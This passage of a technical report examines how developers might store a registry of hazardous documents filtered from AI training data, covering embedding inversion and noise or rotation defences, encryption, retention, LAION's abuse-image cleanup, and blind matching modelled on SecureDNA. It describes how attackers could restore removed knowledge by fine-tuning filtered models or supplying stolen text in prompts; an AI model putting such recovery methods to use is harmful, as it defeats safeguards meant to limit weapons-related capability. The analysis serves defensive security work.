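Here ε is a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. Seputis and colleagues got the best balance at λ = 0.01, which greatly weakened vec2text while search still worked well. With 768 numbers per vector, an identical copy would have a similarity of about 0.96 instead of 1, so the developer could still find it. At λ = 0.1, an identical copy would score about 0.34 and a passage with a true similarity of 0.8 would score about 0.27, with random errors of about 0.03 on each, so the developer couldn't tell the copy from the other passage in a crawl of this size. *TextCrafter* (2025), which designs its noise more carefully, describes the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

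Rounding each number to one byte makes the file four times smaller and needs no tuning. In tests by Seputis and colleagues, rounding barely affected search results but cut the recovered text's BLEU score, which measures word sequences shared with the original, from 56.6 to 24.2 on a set of scientific abstracts. However, they did not retrain the attack on rounded vectors, and they warn that an attacker who did might recover some of the lost detail. An attacker can also still match vectors against an old crawl after rounding and mild noise, because the vectors have to stay accurate enough for the developer to match them.

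Secret transformations keep the similarities intact but make the vectors unreadable to ordinary inversion software. The weakest transformation multiplies every vector by a secret number. An attacker can undo this by rescaling every vector to length 1, as Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*.

A secret rotation is stronger. It changes every number in a vector but leaves the angles between vectors the same, so the developer can rotate the crawl's vectors the same way and match as before. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which uses this method to hide a language model's internal data, notes that an attacker may still be able to work out the rotation. Dar's method looks well suited to this because it already finds approximate rotations between different models, and an exact rotation of a known model's vectors should be easier to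 find. A thief who could match about 1,000 of the vectors to known passages could calculate the rotation directly.

Feng and colleagues propose having a language model write several questions that each document could answer, then storing vectors of the questions instead of the document. Text recovered from these vectors shared about 27 per cent of its words with the original documents, or 34 per cent when the attacker knew about the defence. The method suits a search engine better than a registry, because crawled pages are not questions and would match the stored vectors less closely. The questions may also reveal what makes a document dangerous, and they are short, which is the kind of text vec2text works best on.

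### Encrypting the vectors

A keyed hash of a whole vector would find only identical passages. To find rewrites, the developer could try the banding method used with MinHash. This would mean reducing each vector to a string of bits with SimHash, dividing the bits into bands and applying a keyed hash to each band. If θ is the angle between two vectors, each bit agrees with probability 1 − θ/π. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, that probability is about 0.795, so all the bits in a 64-bit band agree about once in 2.3 million tries. The developer would need about 1.6 million bands to find half of such rewrites. At a similarity of 0.98, 47 bands would be enough, but most matches will be light edits that MinHash can already find.

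Ordinary encryption protects the file while nobody is using it. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vector database suppliers encrypt at most the disk and the network connection, so the vectors are readable in memory during a search. This matters less for a registry than for a search engine that runs all day, because the developer can keep the file encrypted and offline, store the key elsewhere, and decrypt the file only while processing a new crawl.

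Deleting an entry from a vector database can leave its vector on disk. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 vectors from ChromaDB, which reported that they were gone, and then recovered all 500 from the database file. They recommend encrypting vectors and destroying the key to delete an entry. The key must be stored securely, because deleting it from an ordinary SQLite database left traces that an attacker could recover.

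Some encryption schemes still allow search. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) presents one in which a server can find the entries nearest to an encrypted query but can't reliably tell which entries are close to each other. That should make it harder to pair up clusters as Dar does. The server can still see which entries match often, and *More Than You Expect!* (2026) is about attacks that exploit this kind of leakage from encrypted vector search. Anyone with the key can also encrypt candidate pages and test them, as with a keyed hash.

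### File size and new models

The size of the file depends on the number of passages, the number of values in each vector and the precision of each value.

| Format | Size per document | Size of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 5 KB | 5 GB |
| One vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers | 4 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Five passages, 1,024 four-byte numbers each | 20 KB | 20 GB |
| Five passages, 1,024 one-byte numbers each | 5 KB | 5.1 GB |
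| Ten chunks, 256 four-byte numbers each (as in RETSim) | 10 KB | 10 GB |

Vectors also go out of date if the developer switches to a better embedding model, because the developer can't compare new pages with the old entries. Jha and colleagues compared the untranslated vectors of different models and found that, for most pairs of models, the match was no better than chance.

The developer could run the old model alongside the new one and embed every crawl twice, but this is impossible if the old model belongs to a company that has withdrawn it. The developer could also translate the old vectors. This is easier for the developer than for a thief, because the developer can embed the same ordinary pages with both models and learn from the pairs. But even a small translation error could make a rewrite hard to distinguish from a harmless page on the same subject. In tests by Jha and colleagues,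 which used no such pairs, the average similarity between translated vectors and the correct ones ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 on familiar text. That may be good enough for a thief who wants to know what a document is about, but it is too imprecise for a developer that has to apply a strict threshold.

None of this is necessary if the developer has kept the original text, because embedding all one million documents again would take about seven H100-hours and cost around $15.

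## Keeping the original text: what it makes possible and what a thief would gain

An archive of the removed documents takes up 5 GB in the running example, a quarter of the size of the embeddings. It is the most useful format to keep, but a thief who copies it can read the documents directly, without an old crawl, guesswork or inversion software.

### What only the text allows

If the developer keeps the text, it can compute new hashes, fingerprints or vectors whenever it changes a setting, such as the embedding model or the length of the shingles. It can also rerun the text extraction with a new extractor, but only if it archives each page or PDF as the crawler collected it, not just the extracted text. At an assumed 100 KB per page, that increases the file from 5 GB to 100 GB.

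Opinions about what is dangerous change too. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort pathogen data into five levels of risk and warn that their examples for each level are preliminary. They also propose lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, so that researchers can share it quickly. A developer that had kept only hashes couldn't tell which entries concern that pathogen unless it had labelled them in advance. A developer that had kept the text could use a small language model to reassess all million documents for about $33, at the rate Idahl and colleagues achieved, and experts could read the ones whose status seemed to have changed.

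Reading removed documents also helps explain a filter's mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues looked through a random sample and found a question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and some English-to-French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. They suspect translation exercises confused the classifier because it had learned only from English text, an explanation they could not have reached from hashes.

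Documents that a filter got wrong are good examples for training the next filter, but training doesn't require a large archive. O'Brien and colleagues started from 15,231 hazardous papers to build their filter. That many documents from the running example would take up about 76 MB, or 1.5 per cent of the archive.

Withheld material can also serve as a private test. *The WMDP Benchmark* withholds 122 biology questions considered too sensitive to publish. It reports that two models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. This suggests that the milder public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous ones.

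Some safety methods train directly on the unwanted text. *DETER* filters medical documents out of the ordinary training data, then uses some of them to push the model away from medical knowledge. At the largest scale tested, a model trained with filtering alone caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers. A model that also received the extra training needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up.

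Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, used the WMDP papers to teach a model to refuse more precisely. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. Without the marker, the model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent. It refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while a model trained only to refuse refused 97. The method leaves the knowledge in the model by design and relies on attackers not being able to get the weights, so it does not suit a developer that filters data in order to release an open-weight model.

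A developer can usually settle a dispute without an archive. A website owner who objects to an entry usually has a copy of the page, which the developer can hash, match to the entry and review. The archived text is necessary if the owner has only a later version, or if an auditor checks a random sample for false entries.

### What a thief would gain

*The WMDP Benchmark* explains that a dataset of truly dangerous material would make attackers more capable, so its questions cover neighbouring topics instead. O'Brien and colleagues also worked only with a mild stand-in for such material. They released their models and code but, as a precaution, still withheld the documents their filter had removed.

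They also explain why text may matter more than computing power to someone who wants to restore removed knowledge. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, which they acknowledge is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. Good training text is harder to get, and they estimate collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert help.

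Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these retraining runs costs about $50 in computing time. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset, which a stolen archive could supply.

It is less clear how much collecting the data would otherwise cost. The figure of over $200,000 that O'Brien and colleagues cite is a poor guide, because *The WMDP Benchmark* gives it as the cost of the 4,157 multiple-choice questions, not of the corpora. The biology corpus consists of published papers that the benchmark's makers used when writing the questions, so compiling it without writing the questions would probably have cost much less. The makers built the cybersecurity corpus largely by machine. They ran a keyword search on the code-sharing site GitHub, had a language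 model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept those that scored at least 9.

Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so an archive probably saves a thief less sorting work now than it would have then. The thief would still gain the experts' corrections to the models' judgments, along with any text that is no longer public.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is also uncertain how much the effort put into a dataset matters. The WMDP papers worked better for retraining than the filter's top-scoring removals, but O'Brien and colleagues expect the gap would narrow if an attacker had everything the filter removed. In *DETER*, 2.09 million tokens undid the stronger defence, the equivalent of only about 2,000 documents from the running example. But that experiment measured how well a model predicts medical text, which is very different from being able to help with a weapon.

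Biology models provide more direct evidence. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom took part in the fine-tuning, it became better at predicting human-virus sequences it had not seen, and at a task involving SARS-CoV-2 variants. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so the experiment can't be used to measure how much of the lost ability came back.

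They avoided this problem by training protein models both with and without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought the filtered models almost to the level of the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours and cost $47 to $79. A thief with an archive would be in a similar position, since they would also have the removed data. But the tests covered only predictions about proteins, and language models may respond differently.

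A thief may be able to use the text by putting it in a model's prompt, without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, which is additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, largely prevented this. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with text in the prompt.

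Some evidence suggests that people want removed data. In *Can you release a list of all images that were filtered out*, a user called jrtayloriv on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, asked for a list of the images removed from a LAION dataset so they could train models on "the missing information". This was one person asking about sexual images, so it is weak evidence of demand for weapons-related text. But the user asked only for the images' ID numbers, which suggests that a list without any content would have been enough.

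### How the WMDP makers restrict their biology papers

Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the virus data that some developers leave out of training, but that nobody should be able to download it anonymously.

The WMDP project took a similar approach. An early version of its page, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, offered several text collections for download with a password printed beside the link, but readers had to request the biology papers separately. On the request form, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio asks for the applicant's name, email address and affiliations, and the names of any collaborators who might see the papers. Applicants must agree not to share the papers with anyone else without permission. SecureBio tells them to get in touch if the papers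 don't arrive within 24 hours, which leaves little time for background checks.

The restrictions seem to have loosened since. A later copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms links to the biology papers on Hugging Face, where the Center for AI Safety's collection page, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists about 24,500 rows of them. Lee and colleagues trained on 5,000 of the papers and reproduced marked passages in their own paper. This openness may be reasonable for published papers that serve as a mild stand-in for dangerous text, but it would be far too lax for an archive of text that experts had confirmed as dangerous.

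The makers were stricter about disclosing how they had selected the material. According to O'Brien and colleagues, they did not release their list of excluded keywords or say which paper each question came from.

### Laws on holding the text

In some countries, possessing certain documents can be a crime. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 covers possession of information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the Act lists journalism and academic research as examples. Filtering AI training data is not among them, and although the list is not exhaustive, a company would want legal advice before storing such an archive in Britain.

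US export rules depend more on who receives the information. The legal review of WMDP covered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so a developer may need a licence before some of its own reviewers can read a document. These regulations generally don't cover information that is freely available to the public, so the problem is more likely to arise with text from private conversations than with web pages.

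### Keeping less than the full archive

A developer can give up some of the archive's uses to reduce what a thief would gain. The table compares five ways to do this in the running example. The last row assumes the developer removed the million documents at a steady rate over five years.

| What the developer keeps | Size | What the developer loses | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointers into a public crawl | 16 MB | Private documents and withdrawn pages | The location of every listed public page |
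| Only a classifier trained on the text | 1.6 GB | The ability to recognise or review a particular document | A tool that ranks any collection by danger |
| Flagged passages | About 2 GB | The context, and the ability to hash the whole document again | The most dangerous parts |
| Each document encrypted with its own key | 5 GB, plus 32 MB of keys | Only documents whose keys it destroys | Document lengths, or everything if the keys leak |
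| Text less than a year old | 1 GB | The ability to review older entries | The past year's documents |

#### Pointers

Common Crawl stores each page at a fixed position in one of its archive files, so a pointer needs only the crawl, file, position and length, which fit into about 16 bytes. The developer can follow the pointer to get the original HTML and compute new hashes after changing its extractor. Pointers don't work for private chats, pages that only the developer's own crawler collected, or pages that Common Crawl later withdraws.

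A list of pointers is easier to exploit than a list of hashes. A thief with hashes needs about six days to download the whole crawl. A thief with pointers can download just the million listed pages, which takes about 13 minutes if each is 100 KB and the same one-gigabit connection runs at full speed. The developer doesn't need the pointers for matching, so it can encrypt them and keep them offline. It should also avoid fetching listed pages one by one, because the crawl's host could see which pages it requested. Downloading whole archive files, which each hold many pages, would make the listed pages much harder for the host to identify.

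#### Only a classifier

The developer could delete the text after using it to train a filter. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used has about 400 million parameters, or 1.6 GB at four bytes each. A thief who stole it could run it on any crawl. At the higher threshold it would flag about 119 million pages in the running example, so it narrows the search much less than a registry does. But it could find dangerous documents that the registry doesn't list.

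A trained model may also reveal some of its training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines an attack on Evo 2 in which the attacker supplies the beginning of a sequence and checks whether the model continues it with real training data. A classifier returns only a score, so it can't write out a document this way. But models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so a thief might be able to test whether a particular document was in the training data.

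Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping the most sensitive data in secure research environments, where approved researchers can run code on it but can't take it away. They also recommend barring researchers from exporting models trained on the most hazardous data and, where possible, storing derived features, such as embeddings, instead of raw sequences. Storing embeddings would give a registry of text limited protection, since attacks like vec2text can recover much of a short passage from its embedding.

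#### Flagged passages

Keeping only the dangerous part of each document requires a filter that can locate it. The classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues can read 8,192 tokens at once, so it would treat an 800-word document as a single chunk and flag all of it. Lee and colleagues scored individual sentences in the WMDP papers by their similarity to two sets of keywords. Their main threshold marked 40.5 per cent of sentences, which would shrink the archive in the running example to about 2 GB. Other thresholds marked from 25 to 86 per cent.

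Keeping only the hazardous passage leaves out much of what users wrote about themselves in chat logs. But a reviewer who sees only a passage may not know whether it came from a laboratory manual or a safety guideline. Removing the harmless text also saves a thief some of the work of finding the hazardous parts.

#### A separate key for each document

The developer can encrypt each document with its own random 32-byte key and store the keys on a separate system. To delete a document, the developer destroys its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old backups that would be slow to find and edit. But the developer must also destroy any backups of the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that an ordinary database may leave traces of a deleted key on disk.

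Separate keys also make it harder to steal the whole archive unnoticed. If the key system releases no more than 1,000 keys a day, reviewers can work normally, but an intruder using it would need almost three years to open all one million documents. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest such limits for pathogen data. They also suggest planting fake records that legitimate users have no reason to open, so that any access to one is a warning. The developer would need a separate procedure for jobs that use the whole archive, such as embedding it again.

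Encryption normally reveals roughly how long each document is. If lengths were spread evenly over 10,000 values, about 1.27 million crawled documents would share each length. A thief with a classifier like that of O'Brien and colleagues could narrow these to about 12,000, still too many to identify the document. Padding the documents to a few standard sizes would make the lengths almost useless.

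Destroying a document's key leaves its hash in the registry, so the developer will keep excluding the document from training, and a thief may still be able to find it in an old crawl.

#### Fixed retention periods

The developer can also delete all text after a set time. This limits how much a thief can take at once, but it doesn't affect copies already stolen. Privacy law may require a time limit anyway, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it.

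The developer often doesn't need to keep the text of public pages for long, because if a listed page returns in a new crawl, the developer has the text again and can review it or compute new codes. To switch extractors, the developer can run both on the next crawl and convert the entry for every listed page that appears. This will miss pages that are absent from that crawl but return later, so the developer may want to run both extractors on several crawls before retiring the old one.

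A document from a private conversation may never reappear in newly collected data, and the archive may hold the only copy a thief could find. Deleting it early therefore rids the archive of some of its most sensitive text, but the developer can no longer check whether the document should have been removed from the training data. Before deletion, the developer could have a second expert review the document and record the reason for keeping its registry entry.

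## Letting others match without handing over the list

A registry could protect more models if several developers checked their data against it. The simplest way is to give each developer a list of hashes, but a developer with the list can test any document against it, without the registry holder knowing, for as long as it keeps the file. With blind matching, the developer needs the holder's help for every test. Even then, a developer that checks a whole public crawl will learn which documents in the crawl are on the registry.

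### Hash lists for a trusted partner

The image dataset LAION-5B is a well-documented example of a shared list. It consists of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), the group found more than 3,000 suspected instances and had outside confirmation for about a third. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it.

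The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not look at the images. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the team sent the addresses of suspicious images to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The user of such a service never has the list, but its operator sees every query. Such a service can also be slow. Thiel recalled a default limit of five queries per second. At that rate, checking the crawl in the running example would take 80 years.

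In its announcement of the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) reports that it received the lists themselves, as 16.2 million hashes of images and web addresses. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 14 million and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation 2.2 million. LAION checked LAION-5B against these and a further 3,114 hashes from Thiel without having to open a link or look at an image. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British list 18 and Thiel's list 1,714. LAION removed 2,236 links in total, fewer than the sum of the three counts, probably because some links matched more than one list.

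This worked only because LAION already had hashes of the images its dataset links to. Otherwise, it would have had to download billions of images, including the illegal ones, to compute them. LAION had computed the hashes in early 2023 as a defense against tampering. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) had shown that an attacker could buy expired domains that a dataset links to and replace the images there. The paper recommended publishing a hash of each original image so that anyone who downloaded the images later could discard those that had changed.

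A text developer can prepare in the same way by hashing every document when it first processes a crawl. If a partner later shares a list, the developer can check old training data in minutes without opening any of it. Because the hashes are exact, both sides must use the same text extractor and normalisation.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to images its partners knew about, since many of the links are probably dead. But the bound covers only unchanged copies. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* compared the images in a 2018 dataset with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million had the same hash, because websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the others. Before LAION's search, Thiel guessed that the dataset held two to five times as much abuse material as his team had found.

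LAION also had to trust the hash lists, because it couldn't check them for mistakes. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, separately sent it 399 ordinary links to legal images that might reveal private information about children. LAION could inspect these images and found that many contained nothing sensitive, though it removed all the links anyway.

More than 99.99 per cent of the hashes from the two child-protection bodies matched nothing in LAION-5B, so LAION learned nothing from them about where those images were. But a recipient of such a list could later test the unmatched hashes against other collections.

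### Comparing the old and new versions

LAION couldn't simply remove the links to suspected abuse images and republish its dataset. Other people still had copies of the old version, and by comparing the two they could have obtained a list of the 2,236 removed links.

Thiel had pointed out in his interview with Hendrix that sites that host datasets often keep a public log of changes, so deleting a few thousand addresses would publish those addresses. His team could not find a way to clean the dataset without providing "a roadmap to the material itself". He concluded that its makers would have to change it much more drastically.

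LAION's answer was to remove tens of millions of other links along with those to suspected abuse material. One version of Re-LAION-5B has about 65 million fewer links than the original, and a stricter version has 176 million fewer. LAION also encourages people who still have the old dataset to compare it with the new one and delete every link missing from the new one. The comparison gives them a complete removal list without showing which links were removed as suspected abuse material.

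The smaller pool of removals contains about one of the 2,236 links for every 29,000 removed, and the larger pool about one for every 79,000. These figures are only an upper bound on how well the links are hidden. Someone looking for them would have to search at most the whole pool and might have to search much less, so a large pool isn't necessarily safe.

The method is less suitable for the running example because the registry is much longer. LAION's smaller pool was about 1.1 per cent of its dataset. The same share of 12.7 billion documents is 142 million, or at most 142 removals for each of the million dangerous documents. To match LAION's ratio of one in 29,000, the developer would have to remove 29 billion documents, more than twice as many as the crawl contains. If the registry listed only 20,000 documents that filters miss, removing 142 million would give at most 7,100 removals for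 each real entry.

A developer that keeps its training data private doesn't need decoy removals, because outsiders have no cleaned version to compare with the crawl. But if it shares the registry with a partner, the partner can always compare its own data before and after the match to see what was removed.

### How blind matching works

Blind matching uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which is a keyed hash that two parties compute together, one holding the text and the other the key. *RFC 9497*, a technical specification by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, specifies that the party with the text learns the hash but nothing about the key, while the party with the key learns neither the text nor the hash.

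The calculation uses a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together. In a suitable group, raising an element to a power is easy, but working out which power somebody used is practically impossible. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve. If the group has a prime number p of elements, exponents that differ by a multiple of p give the same result.

Suppose a partner wants to know whether document x is on the registry, and a key server holds the secret key k.

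1. The partner hashes the document to an element of the group, M(x).
2. It picks a random number β and sends the server the blinded value M(x)^β.
3. The server raises this to its secret key and returns M(x)^(βk).
4. The partner removes the blinding by raising the result to 1/β, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by β modulo p. This leaves M(x)^k.
5. The partner or a separate database compares M(x)^k with the registry, which stores M(d)^k for every removed document d.

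An example with small numbers shows how the blinding cancels out. Multiplication modulo 23 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, and the powers of 4 then repeat every 11 exponents. If the document's hash is 4 and β is 3, the partner calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. A server with the key 5 calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3, and sends that back. The partner removes the blinding by raising 3 to the power 1/β, which is 4 because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1 when divided by 11. The result is 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. Raising the original hash directly to the key gives the same number, because 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves 12.

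The server receives only 18. Any of the ten possible hashes other than 1 could have produced that number with a suitable β, so 18 doesn't reveal which one the partner started with. In this example, the partner could easily find the key by trying every exponent, but a real group has far too many elements for that.

A faulty or dishonest server could use the wrong key, which would make listed documents appear unlisted. The specification by Davidson and colleagues includes a version in which the server proves that it used the secret key matching its public key, without revealing the secret key. A single short proof can cover a batch of documents.

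The registry's holder must also decide where to keep the list. If the partner has a copy, nobody else learns which documents matched, but the partner could test documents freely if the key leaked. If the list stays in a separate database, the partner can't keep a copy, but whoever runs the database can see which entries match.

### Splitting the key

To make the key harder to steal, the holder can use Shamir secret sharing to split it among several servers. A chosen number of servers can then compute the hash together, but any smaller group learns nothing about the key.

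To split the key 5 from the example so that any two of three servers can use it, the holder picks a random line whose value at position zero is 5. If the line is 5 + 4i, its values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 13 and 17. Dividing these by 11 leaves remainders of 9, 2 and 6, and each server gets one remainder as its share. Two points determine a line, so any two shares are enough to determine the key, but with only one share, every key is equally possible.

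The servers never need to reassemble the key. For servers 1 and 2, the key is twice the first share minus the second, and 2 × 9 − 2 = 16 leaves 5. The first server therefore raises the partner's blinded value, 18, to the power 2 × 9 and gets 6. The second raises it to −2 and gets 12. The partner multiplies the two answers, and 72 leaves 3, the same result that the single server returned. In general, if each server i has a share kᵢ and a public multiplier λᵢ,

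k = Σ λᵢkᵢ, so Π X^(λᵢkᵢ) = X^k

where X is the blinded value.

The holder can change the key without the original text. If the new key is k′, raising every stored code to the power k′/k turns M(d)^k into M(d)^k′. The servers can also regularly replace their shares of the key without changing the key itself, so that a thief who breaks into one server this month and another next month can't combine the stolen shares.

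### Screening DNA orders

SecureDNA, a free service for companies that make DNA to order, does this kind of matching. It checks each order against a list of hazardous sequences without revealing the list to the company or the order to SecureDNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes the design.

The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long. It blinds each piece, has the key servers hash it and sends the result to a database, which looks for matches. The database stores only keyed codes, so its operators don't need to know what the hazards are. They learn the length of each order, which stored codes it matched, if any, and possibly whether it shares any pieces with other orders.

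Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. Over 99 per cent of the sequences passed. The system raised no random false alarms, and every gene it refused was closely related to the hazard it had matched.

The database can also return a signed, dated receipt with the number of pieces it checked and the version of the list it used. A registry could issue similar receipts to developers that want to show a regulator they have checked their data. A receipt wouldn't prove that a developer checked all its training data or removed the documents that matched.

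An attacker with a company's access could submit generated sequences to see which ones match the hazard list, so the key servers limit how many pieces each company can hash. According to an early web page of the Secure DNA Project, there are over a billion times as many possible sequences as queries expected from all the world's DNA orders a decade later. Even using all of those queries to probe the list would reveal only a tiny part of it.

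The limits do less to hide whether a well-known virus is on the list, because an attacker has far fewer sequences to test. The project therefore proposed adding decoys from organisms that could plausibly be dangerous but aren't of real concern. A researcher whose order was refused would then learn only that somebody considered the organism a possible risk.

### An independent analysis of SecureDNA

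In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026) examined the system's source code and checked its communication procedures with formal methods, which search a mathematical model for logical flaws. In a conference talk, they called SecureDNA "the most promising screening system".

They did not break the cryptography, and they found that the secrecy of customers' orders was well protected. The weakness was that the servers couldn't be sure who was contacting them, although the companies could be sure which server they had reached. Under certain conditions, an attacker could therefore pose as a legitimate company and get around the query limits.

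The researchers rated the risk as low because an attacker would first need to control or impersonate a server, and the SecureDNA team would probably notice the extra queries. The team fixed the problem in version 1.1.0 by changing about five lines of code. It told the researchers that it relied mainly on monitoring to stop abuse. The researchers would prefer stronger protocols, since monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years.

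The two sides also disagreed about how much keeping the list secret matters. The SecureDNA team said secrecy was not very important, except for newly discovered hazards that few people know about, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues consider secrecy an important goal, and note that the system could be much simpler without it. They add that knowing which altered sequences are on the list would help someone evade detection.

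The team's argument is weaker for a registry of removed text. SecureDNA covers the controlled pathogens that governments list publicly, so much of what it screens for is already public, while experts' judgements about individual web documents usually aren't. But in both cases, the most sensitive entries are the ones outsiders can't find in public sources.

According to the same analysis, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break SecureDNA's hashing method. This matters for a registry because a thief could keep a stolen list for decades. With such a computer, anyone who had hashed one document of their own could calculate the key from the result and then test other documents against the stolen list.

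### Edited and rewritten copies

An oblivious pseudorandom function can only show whether two inputs are identical, so SecureDNA catches altered sequences by calculating likely variants in advance and adding them to the list. For some hazards, it lists every version of a 42-letter piece with one letter changed. There are 126 of these, since each position can hold three other letters.

Storing a code for every one-word variant doesn't work for whole documents. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an 800-word document has about eight million versions that differ by one word. A registry of a million such documents would need eight trillion codes, and somebody who changed two words would still evade it.

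MinHash bands are much more practical. Two similar documents usually share at least one band, so the holder can store a blinded hash of each band and look for exact matches. The 16 million codes in the running example take 512 MB at 32 bytes each. As with PUFFER's keys, each band should contain eight minima instead of four, to limit accidental matches.

Matching embeddings this way costs far more. The SimHash scheme needs about 1.6 million bands per passage to find half of all rewrites at a cosine similarity of 0.8. With five passages per document, the crawl would require about 10¹⁷ evaluations. Even if a processor core could do 20,000 evaluations per second, this would cost around $70 million at five cents per core-hour.

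### What it would cost for a crawl

With 16 MinHash bands per document, matching the 12.7 billion documents in the running example takes about 203 billion evaluations. At an assumed 20,000 evaluations per second per core, each key server needs about 2,800 core-hours, which cost about $140. A server with 100 cores would finish in about 28 hours.

If the partner needs answers from three servers, those answers cost about $420 in total. The partner performs two similar calculations for each band, one to blind it and one to unblind it, which adds about $280. It also has to send 6.5 TB of blinded values to each server and receive the same amount back. Each transfer takes about 14 hours on a one-gigabit connection.

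A commercial developer therefore has enough compute for blind matching of edited copies. Exact matching takes even less, about 176 core-hours per server, because each document needs only one evaluation.

### Why query limits fail for a crawl

A DNA company checks only what its customers order, a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, but a developer has to check every document in its crawl. A dishonest partner that wants to find the listed documents in the same crawl needs to make the same 203 billion evaluations and will get the same answers, so no limit on evaluations can stop it without also stopping an honest developer.

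A lower limit delays both equally. If the holder let each partner check 2.14 billion documents a month, the size of the August 2026 Common Crawl release, checking the crawl in the running example would take about six months. By the end, the partner would know which of its documents were on the registry.

Monitoring doesn't solve this either. SecureDNA records how many matches each user gets, because an unusual pattern may indicate an attack. In the running example, an honest partner should get no more than about one match per 12,700 documents. A partner that submitted only papers on a particular pathogen might get many more, which would alert the holder. But a partner allowed to check the whole crawl doesn't need to select papers this way, so its match rate would look normal.

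The partner has to know which documents matched in order to remove them, so cryptography can hide only the rest of the list. Sherman and colleagues make the same point about SecureDNA, listing as an inherent limitation that the company and its customer learn the result.

Suppose 300,000 of the registry's million entries are in a partner's crawl. The partner will identify all 300,000 with either blind matching or an ordinary hash list. Blind matching protects only the other 700,000, such as pages that have disappeared and documents from private chats. An ordinary list would let the partner search older crawls for those entries without anyone knowing, whereas blind matching would require it to submit each older crawl to the key servers. A partner with a good reason to train on all of those crawls would still find most of the public entries. *Olmo 3*, for example, reports training on data from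 104 releases.

| Method | What the partner can learn | What the holder of the list sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hash list | Every entry it can find a copy of, now or later | Nothing |
| Lookup service | Every entry it submits a copy of | Every query and its result |
| Blind matching against a database | Every entry it submits a copy of | The number of queries and which entries match |
| Removal list with decoys | A pool that contains the listed documents in its crawl | Which crawl it prepared the list for |

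Of these methods, only decoys leave the partner unsure whether a matching document in its own crawl is hazardous. The partner loses some harmless data, as with Re-LAION-5B. The size of the pool is only an upper limit on how much the decoys could hide.

Blind matching is also unnecessary for a crawl that anyone can download, because the holder can already read every document the partner would submit. The holder could compare the crawl with its own list and send the partner a list of pages to remove. For exact copies, the hashing would cost less than a dollar, and the partner would learn just as much as it would from blind matching.

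### Where blind matching is more useful

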